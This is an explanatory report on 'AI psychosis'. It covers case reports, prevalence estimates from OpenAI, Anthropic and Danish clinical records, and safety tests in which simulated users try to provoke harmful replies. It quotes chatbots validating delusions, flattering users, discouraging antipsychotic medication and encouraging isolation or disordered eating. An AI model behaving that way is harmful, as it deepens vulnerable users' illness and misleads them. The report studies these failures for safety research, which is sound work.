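Isolation was the most common consequence, in 105 reports, followed by relationship breakdown in 61. Another 39 mentioned a hospital admission and 31 mentioned losing a job. Four relatives or friends described a suicide. Only eight people said they had recovered.

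Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, given in 37 reports (20.0%), compared with 36 for creativity or leisure and 34 for emotional support. Most reports (68.1%) concerned ChatGPT, which is not a companion app, while 15 concerned Character.AI and one concerned Replika. The single report is little evidence of whether Replika is safe, because Replika users may not have heard of the project.

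Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations that April. They also suggest that growing use of chatbots could explain the timing. The reporting form may also have skewed the dates, since it opened in August and people tend to report recent events.

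Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work, and the project's chief executive is a co-author. If these interests had any effect, they would probably bias the research in opposite directions.

### What users and relatives each leave out

The first-hand and second-hand reports differ so much that the combined figures can be misleading.

| Feature | Users' own reports (95) | Reports by relatives and others (90) |
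|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Relatives reported loss of insight more often, which is unsurprising because people who lose insight do not recognise that they are ill. Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may also be more likely to come forward about severe cases.

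The wording of the relatives' form probably explains some of the other gaps. The form included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious, alive or a real person, but none about earlier diagnoses. Of all 185 reports, 32.4% mentioned a previous mental illness, but this doesn't show that the other two-thirds had been well. Among people who wrote about themselves, more than half had a previous diagnosis.

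The form also had no question for relatives about what the chatbot had written, and many of them had probably not seen the conversation. This may be why 20 users but only one relative or friend described a chatbot encouraging harm. A husband can say when his wife stopped seeing her friends, but he may not know whether a chatbot suggested it. Reports would be most useful if the user and a relative separately described the same events.

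### How far the raters agreed about encouragement

Before Morrin settled their disagreements, the raters agreed in 83.8% of reports on whether a chatbot had encouraged harm. They would often have agreed by chance, because most reports didn't mention encouragement. If two people each marked one report in six at random as containing encouragement, they would agree on about 72% of reports.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the amount by which raters beat chance and divides it by the most they could have beaten it by:

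kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For encouragement of harm, kappa was 0.44, which implies that the raters would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. They exceeded that by about 13 percentage points out of a possible 29. For death by suicide, which leaves little room for interpretation, kappa was 1.

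The raters disagreed about encouragement in 30 reports, more than the 21 in which the study recorded it. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, because the raters could also answer "possibly mentioned". Still, someone other than Morrin might have reached a noticeably different total. The study's single category also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that agreed with a harmful plan from one that proposed it. Raters of chat logs had similar trouble, even though they could read the messages.

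### Two patients with more than one explanation

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he hardly slept, talked at length with GPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. His partner and a friend went with him to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features and detained him.

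He later gave the doctors a transcript, which began after he took the drugs and ended while he was waiting to be detained. The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, and treated his question as a sign that he still had it. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

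Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness. Lack of sleep, gambling debts and stress at work may also have contributed. His recovery doesn't show what made him ill, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and stayed off ChatGPT during the same period.

The evidence that the chatbot influenced him is stronger for his refusal of olanzapine, since he gave its advice as a reason at the time. But he later stopped taking the drug at another hospital, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he may simply not have wanted it.

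In the second case, the chats began well before the crisis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. Its answers to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

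There were several other possible causes. She probably had a viral illness, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and had a family history of mood disorder. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can cause mania in someone who has never used a chatbot. But she also recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. The lost sleep may have brought on an episode she would otherwise have had later, and the chatbot may have supplied some of the beliefs that went with it.

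### Seven ways the reports can mislead

Everyone who filled in the Human Line Project's form already suspected that a chatbot had done harm. The relatives' version asked what type of harm the chatbot had caused and listed 13 kinds, with no option for "no harm". The Hustle reports that the support group also vets its members because AI supporters had trolled its early versions. But self-selection can also leave out some of the worst cases, including people who still trust their chatbot and people who died without any relative knowing about the chats.

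People also remember selectively. After recovering, the man who had taken drugs wrote an account of his psychosis for the case report. He discussed his trust in AI, his attachment to the chatbot and his "altered state", but did not mention the drugs. If he had sent the same account to a support group, its readers would not have learned the most likely cause. Relatives' memories have other gaps, and only five of the 90 second-hand reports included how long the person had been using the chatbot.

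Cause and effect are also easy to get the wrong way round. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. During eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe he could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and he contacted several politicians about it. Early mania might have driven some of his use. He had begun using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, before he turned to personal matters, which is some evidence that the chatbot contributed to his mania. But the start of a first manic episode is hard to date, and such episodes often occur at about his age.

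The number of reports about a product means little without the number of people who use it. The Human Line Project received 126 reports about ChatGPT and 15 about Character.AI. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Kentucky cites 20 million monthly users for Character.AI in its lawsuit. On these figures, Character.AI had about five times as many reports per user. This does not prove that Character.AI is more dangerous, since its younger users and the wide publicity around lawsuits against it could also explain the difference. Studies that search hospital records, such as *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, at least start from a known number of patients.

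News coverage focuses disproportionately on deaths. Of the 61 news articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded an outcome, 35 (57%) concerned a suicide, compared with four of 185 reports (2%) in the Human Line Project's data. People usually report isolation and damaged relationships, so newspapers alone give a badly distorted picture of typical reports. Widely reported stories may also influence later reports, because people who read about "AI psychosis" can come to see their own experience in the same terms.

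Lawsuits affect both which cases become known and how people describe them. At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit, while only four noted any alternative explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that the seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI that November claimed ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. That may be true of those plaintiffs, but their lawyers would also want to emphasise it. Some people who complained to the FTC also wanted compensation, though that doesn't make their accounts false.

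Finally, nobody has verified most of the diagnoses. "Psychosis" and "delusions" were boxes that relatives could tick on the project's form. The raters recorded a suspected first episode of mental illness in 83 reports, but they agreed poorly on this (kappa 0.35), and the relatives' form had no question about earlier illness. Even doctors who examine the patient may need time to reach a diagnosis. The 13-year-old's depressive episode, which helped to explain her earlier symptoms, came about two months after her parents took her to hospital.

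### Two thousand deaths a week

A simple calculation puts numbers on the sceptics' point that some users would die by suicide anyway. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, the latest year with figures. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), that is a rate of 8.9 per 100,000. If OpenAI's users died by suicide at the same rate and its chatbots had no effect on them, the expected number would be:

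1.2 billion × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year, or about 2,050 a week

The true base rate among users may be different. WHO had to model the figures for 97 countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, and it thinks under-reporting is likely. OpenAI's users also aren't representative of the world's population; for example, few of them are small children. If their rate were a third lower or higher, the estimate would be about 1,400 or 2,700 suicides a week.

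Because these people use the chatbot weekly, many of those who died would have used it in the last few days of their lives. In 20 of the articles that Chung and colleagues studied, the crisis or death came within 48 hours of chatbot use. Among so many users, this would often happen by coincidence, though it may look damning in a single case.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he estimated that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them used ChatGPT, about 1,500 might have talked to it before they died. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. The calculation doesn't show that they told the chatbot they were suicidal, and some may have used it only for unrelated tasks, such as finding a recipe.

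The base rate of suicide among users is no defence for the chatbot, because it is estimated on the assumption that chatbots have no effect and so cannot show whether they do. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, about 100 more users would die each week, or more than 5,000 a year. A 5% reduction would save as many. Either effect would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about the base rate. A high base rate also would not excuse a fatal mistake by a chatbot in a particular case.

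In an individual case, what was said in the conversation is more informative than when it took place. Few of the 2,050 people would have been offered help with a suicide plan, as Adam Raine's parents allege their son was.

Base rates also differ between events. Divorce and job loss are common, so thousands of heavy chatbot users will experience them regardless of what the chatbot writes, but journeys like Thongbue Wongbandue's have a base rate close to zero.

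### What a single case can establish

One authentic transcript can prove that a failure is possible. The case that Shah and Morrin describe shows that GPT-4o can discourage a patient from taking an antipsychotic. It would show this even if drugs had caused the patient's whole illness and he would have refused the medicine anyway.

Doctors can also learn from case reports what to look for. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose antipsychotic seemed to have little effect after six weeks. A peer-support worker who had won his trust found that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. Noah agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. He improved over about three months after his doctors switched him to injections and helped him use the chatbot less. Palaniyappan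 and Krishnadas call Noah a likely contributor, but acknowledge that his lack of insight could also have led him to skip doses. They advise doctors to ask about chatbots when a drug appears not to be working, which is useful whichever explanation is right.

### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, a medicine taken for morning sickness, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Analysts look for a signal, which is a reaction reported with one drug more often than they would expect. Other researchers then test the signal by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Morrin and colleagues call their own study "preliminary signal detection", which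 seems fair.

Suicide was the outcome in eight of the ten news articles about Character.AI, compared with 27 of the 51 about ChatGPT. The difference may reflect what editors chose to print, because all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, whose cases seldom made the news unless they had died. Several articles could also concern the same death. A signal like this therefore needs testing before an analyst concludes that Character.AI carries a particular risk of suicide.

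Analysts also check whether a suspected drug reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. Abesadze and colleagues summarise the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative through a chatbot. Her delusions returned after treatment, while she was still using the chatbot, which would normally strengthen the suspicion that it contributed. But she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic, and before the first episode she had been using stimulants and gone two nights without sleep.

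A few reports can be convincing when the harm is rare and has a distinctive cause. The limb defects that thalidomide caused were so unusual that doctors suspected the drug after seeing relatively few affected babies. The closest equivalent for chatbots is the case of a 60-year-old man, also in Abesadze and colleagues' review, who became paranoid after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's advice. Bromide poisoning is now very rare, and a blood test can confirm it, so the main uncertainty is what the chatbot told him. Most of the harms reported to the Human Line Project, such as isolation and broken relationships, have many possible causes and no such test.

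Chatbots are harder to monitor than drugs in one respect, because a company can change its model overnight while a tablet keeps the same ingredients. A useful report would therefore name the model and give the date, and would also note any drug use, earlier diagnoses and loss of sleep. But a chatbot report, unlike a drug report, can include a complete record of what the person received. Shah and Morrin's patient took an old prompt from his own record and put it to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

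## How often it happens

Nobody has yet measured how often chatbots lead people into harmful acts. The nearest estimates count warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) describes a search of Danish psychiatric records by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard.

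| Estimate | Out of | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with Claude | The chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information | 0.076% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Patients of a regional psychiatric service | Notes suggesting that chatbot use may have done harm | 38 of nearly 54,000, or 0.07% |

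All three results are close to 7 in 10,000, but this is a coincidence, because they counted different things. OpenAI counted people who seemed ill, regardless of what ChatGPT wrote to them. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could mislead a user, whether or not anyone came to harm. Olsen and colleagues could count only patients whose clinicians had written something about a chatbot.

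### ChatGPT users who seem to be in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to 560,000 people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

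OpenAI is concerned about attachment when people, for example, neglect their relationships or obligations in favour of the chatbot. This is a much stricter test than whether someone calls a chatbot a friend, as about 8% of American adult internet users do.

These figures describe users' apparent condition, not the chatbot's effect on them. A man who had schizophrenia long before he used ChatGPT could count towards the 0.07% if he tells it about the voices he hears, even if it replies sensibly. Roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so some users would show signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT influenced no one.

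Signs of suicidal planning are also far more common than suicide. At the worldwide rate, about 1,400 out of 800 million people would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT about their plans, they would make up fewer than 1 in 800 of the 1.2 million.

A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could work out the yearly total by following accounts over time, but its article gives only the weekly share.

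The article also leaves out how often ChatGPT replied badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would mean very different numbers of people receiving a dangerous reply.

A later OpenAI update covers the safety of replies from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, but not how common such conversations are. If the old percentages still held for OpenAI's current 1.2 billion weekly users, each week 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. Those percentages may no longer hold, because both the users and the models have changed.

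### Why rare cases are hard to count

Companies use software to search for these signs because there are too many messages for people to read. When the signs are rare, even very accurate software can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 500 of a million users are having a psychotic episode, and a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
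|---|---|---|---|
| Having an episode | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not having an episode | about 1,000 | about 998,500 | 999,500 |
| All users | about 1,400 | about 998,600 | 1,000,000 |

The detector correctly leaves unflagged 99.9% of the people who are not having an episode, but only 29% of the people it flags are having one. A company that reported the share of users flagged would give a figure of 0.14%, nearly three times the true figure of 0.05%.

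If the company knows how often its detector makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases found − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.14% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.05%. But the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the estimate from the same 1,400 flags would fall by half, to about 250 real cases.

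Missed cases are even harder to measure. Clinicians could read a sample of the flagged conversations and quickly learn how many were false alarms. But the 100 people the detector missed are among nearly a million it did not flag, so if clinicians checked 10,000 of those at random, they would expect to find about one.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially, and that later figures may not be comparable. But the article doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct the figures themselves. Some of 800 million people are bound to be ill, so false alarms can't explain the whole psychosis figure, though a false-alarm rate of 0.07% would in principle be enough to produce it. The true figure could also be higher than 0.07%, since people can hide their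 symptoms from a chatbot as they do from a doctor.

### False beliefs and regretted messages on Claude

Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. They graded each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

For beliefs, "severe" meant that the chatbot confirmed a delusion, such as belief in a government plot against the user, or supplied made-up information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) met this definition. Outright invention was uncommon in conversations rated moderate or severe, and the chatbot more often validated what the user already believed. In some, it told users that ordinary glitches and coincidences proved they were being stalked, or agreed that they were prophets.

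For actions, "severe" meant that the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. The rate of severe cases was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Some users asked at every step what to write to a romantic interest, and the chatbot told them the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users seemed to have acted on it by ending a relationship, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators, and most went on believing it. A user could be counted just for telling the chatbot that it had opened their eyes, so the 0.048% doesn't measure how many users acted on a false belief.

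In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it. The paper's examples of what these users wrote include "I should have listened to my own intuition". Of all the estimates, this one comes closest to measuring acts that a chatbot influenced. Most of these acts were far less serious than those in the lawsuits, although some damaged relationships.

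Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see what a user did afterwards unless the user mentioned it in the same chat. They also left out conversations where users showed malicious intent, which might have excluded conversations like Jaswant Singh Chail's.

False alarms could instead make the figures too high. The software's grade was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for every conversation that was not severe. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

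The rate also varied widely between kinds of conversation. About 40% of use was for software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Signs of actual distortion were more common among users who were strongly attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly for company.

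Complaints would be a poor way to find these cases. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common in this collection during 2025. But users choose which conversations to rate, so the rise may reflect a change in who gave feedback.

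### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Olsen and colleagues searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings of these words. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read all 181 and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

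The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six patients' notes described worsening suicidal thoughts or questions to the chatbot about self-harm, and five patients had an eating disorder that had become worse. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 0.07% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many psychiatric patients chatbots harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. The study period also began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some patients may have finished treatment before they ever tried a chatbot. The 30% figure (38 of the 126 patients) is not reliable either, because a doctor is more likely to write down that a patient uses ChatGPT if it seems to be causing trouble.

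The notes can't establish cause either, as Aarhus University's *New research* acknowledges. Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right that many more cases are undetected, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes contained relevant mentions of AI. The researchers judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", most often because a chatbot had reinforced an existing condition. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. That last group supports the sceptics' point that a technology can feature in people's delusions without contributing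 to them. Counting every patient who talks about AI would therefore greatly overstate the number whom chatbots may have affected.

Clinicians have had very different experiences. The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) reports that John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a surge of patients with chatbot-related psychosis after reading the news, but it never came. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year. She found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. With so few people, the true share among similar defendants could plausibly be from 1% to 22%. Courts seldom send well people to a forensic psychiatrist, so almost nothing can be inferred from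 her cases about ordinary users.

### No estimate for companion apps

None of these samples comes from a companion app. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose chatbots, and the Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika.

Rates on companion apps could well be higher, since their users tend to be lonelier and the apps encourage the kind of attachment that was associated with more distortion on Claude. Cases would also be harder to count, because a detector might mistake a vampire role-play for a delusion, and across millions of role-plays even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

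Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions so that others can compare chatbots. Character.AI and Replika could use these instructions to grade their own conversations, although they would first need to check how well the grading identifies fiction.

### What only the companies can check

Chatbot companies hold the full chat logs and know how much each person uses the product, which accounts their safety software has flagged and how users responded when the model changed. Outsiders usually see only the totals that a company chooses to publish. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that in October 2026, almost four years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of it.

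Even the companies may not know how common the problem used to be. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

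OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing unflattering figures. But OpenAI is defending lawsuits in which the frequency of harm may matter, and both companies chose their own definitions. An independent check would be worthwhile even if both companies reported every number honestly, because a small change in a definition or an error rate can halve or double the result.

The main objection to outside access is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names may not disguise someone who has described her job, her town and her divorce. But researchers could check a lot without reading private chats. They could write the definitions, have the company apply them to a random sample inside its own systems, and publish the totals. Independent clinicians could measure the error rates by reading conversations from users who had agreed to this. There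 is therefore a strong case for giving outsiders totals and error rates, but not everyone's messages.

### What a registry or cohort study would need

Companies can see users' conversations and hospitals can see what happens to patients afterwards, but neither has both kinds of information. Morrin and colleagues propose combining them. Clinicians would file short reports of suspected cases, and patients who agreed would donate their transcripts. Researchers would then link these to records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. To protect patients, they would store names separately and work in secure computer systems.

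A registry of this kind would need an agreed definition of a case and a known population. The Danish service, for example, covers about 1.4 million residents. If its staff asked every new patient about chatbot use, they could estimate how many residents a year develop a serious problem in which a chatbot may have played a part. They should also ask about helpful use, and ask patients whose illness seems unrelated to chatbots the same questions.

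To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would also need to study people who did not become ill. In a cohort study, they would recruit people while they were well, record their chatbot use and follow them for years. If 1 in 4,000 people developed psychosis each year and heavy chatbot use doubled that rate, researchers would need about 94,000 heavy users and the same number of other people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

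A case-control study would be far cheaper. Researchers would compare the past chatbot use of patients in a first episode of psychosis with that of similar healthy people. If 10% of the healthy group were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, about 18% of the patients would be heavy users. A study with about 280 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

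Early symptoms can increase chatbot use, so researchers would need to know how much patients used chatbots before they first became unwell. Patients are unlikely to remember this accurately. Companies' usage records would be much more reliable, and patients could agree to share them. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. That study could show how chatbot use and symptoms change together, but not how many users become ill, because everyone in it will already have a mental illness.

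## Whether safer design reduces the harm

Companies can make a chatbot safer without waiting years for a cohort study. They can have another program play a person in danger, check how the chatbot replies, then change the product and test it again. These tests have found large differences between chatbots, and some newer models do much better than older ones. But a simulated user can't be harmed, so the tests can't show whether safer replies change how people behave.

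### Nine simulated users on Replika

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a man who blames women for his lack of a sexual relationship. Language models drafted each user's life story, personality and way of speaking, and a clinical psychologist picked the best drafts.

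Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users. The researchers gave each simulated user a paid Replika account in girlfriend or boyfriend mode. Each user began with 40 exchanges of small talk, because an app may treat a new account differently from an established one, and then went through nine scenarios. Four were specific to the type of user, such as a depressed person withdrawing from friends, and five were the same for everyone, such as sharing financial details. This made 25 different scenarios. Another program checked each message before it went to Replika and sent it back for rewriting if it was out of character.

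GPT-5 then labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless.

| Simulated user | Harmful replies | Worst scenario specific to that user |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Compensating for eating, and social judgement (62.5% each) |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Substance use (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawal from other people (46.9%) |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasy (31.2%) |
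| Anxiety | 7.3% | None (0% in all four) |

The harmful replies were often warm. When a user with an eating disorder felt guilty about eating and planned to make up for it, Replika replied, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." It told a depressed user, "You don't need anyone else."

More than 90% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user. When the user had just stated an intention to do something risky, 65.8% of the replies were harmful. Only 79 replies in the test redirected the user or set a boundary, and one of those was harmful.

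Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but this result comes from only two conversations. It may reflect years of public attention to suicide. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a similar pattern in other chatbots, which have become better at handling suicidal thoughts but still struggle with most other conditions.

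GPT-5's labels are also less reliable than they look. They matched the researchers' labels on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges checked by hand. But if about 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the test overall, labelling every reply harmless would have matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time.

The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's overall rate of 15.2%.

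### Whether newer models do better

Simulated users may not write like people in a real delusional spiral. DelusionEval, the test by Moore and colleagues, avoids this problem by using 589 extracts from 18 people's chat logs. The researchers showed each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its next reply. They then moved on to the user's next real message, whatever the model had written.

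In the original chats, 86.2% of the scored replies endorsed a delusion or did something closely related. Every model tested had a lower rate, partly because the researchers had picked extracts in which the chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but its rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. The rerun also lacked any saved memories and hidden instructions that the original chatbot had used.

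It is therefore fairer to compare newer models with 50.3% than with 86.2%. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still a large improvement. But progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%, and one version of Grok 4.20 reached 70.0%.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models were generally safer. The researchers simulated users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to approve a risky plan. In each of 810 conversations, a simulated user spent up to ten turns trying to get a harmful reply from one of nine models. The researchers scored the conversations from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

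Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer versions scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Scores were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and much better for those with no mental health problem.

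A panel of 27 clinicians rated only 1% of a sample of these exchanges as clearly artificial. But the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, so the results don't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford points out.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), two analysts from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. They sent each chatbot 180 messages and scored the replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

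| Chatbot | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi (companion app) | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika (companion app) | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.AI (companion app) | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a fringe social network popular with the far right, and its replies often went further than the user had. Among the other nine chatbots, the companion apps averaged 2.0 and the general-purpose chatbots 1.5. Some of this gap may be because the analysts configured the companions as friends who were "edgy", "judgement-free" and "unafraid to speak the truth".

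Grok 4 did well in this test but worst in the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues. Character.AI did better than Replika in this test but much worse with Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users. A chatbot can evidently oppose hatred of migrants firmly and still go along with a manic user's grand plans, so a single ranking of safe and unsafe chatbots would be misleading.

### Eight safeguards

Most proposals for safer design use one or more of eight safeguards. Some of these safeguards clearly change what chatbots write, but so far no study has shown that any of the eight reduces harmful acts.

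| Safeguard | What triggers it | Evidence that it changes replies | Evidence that it changes users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Signs of suicidal or violent intent | Newer models discourage harm more often in tests | None yet |
| Break reminder | Time spent chatting | Not intended to | None yet for chatbots |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | The start of a chat, or a set interval | Not intended to | No effect on opinions in one trial |
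| No claims of feeling or love | Always on | Some models make far fewer such claims than others | Slightly less attachment to colder chatbots |
| Memory off by default | Always on unless the user changes it | Indirect | None yet |
| Limit on long sessions | A number of messages or hours | Indirect, as replies get worse in longer chats | None yet |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of serious danger | Not intended to | None yet |
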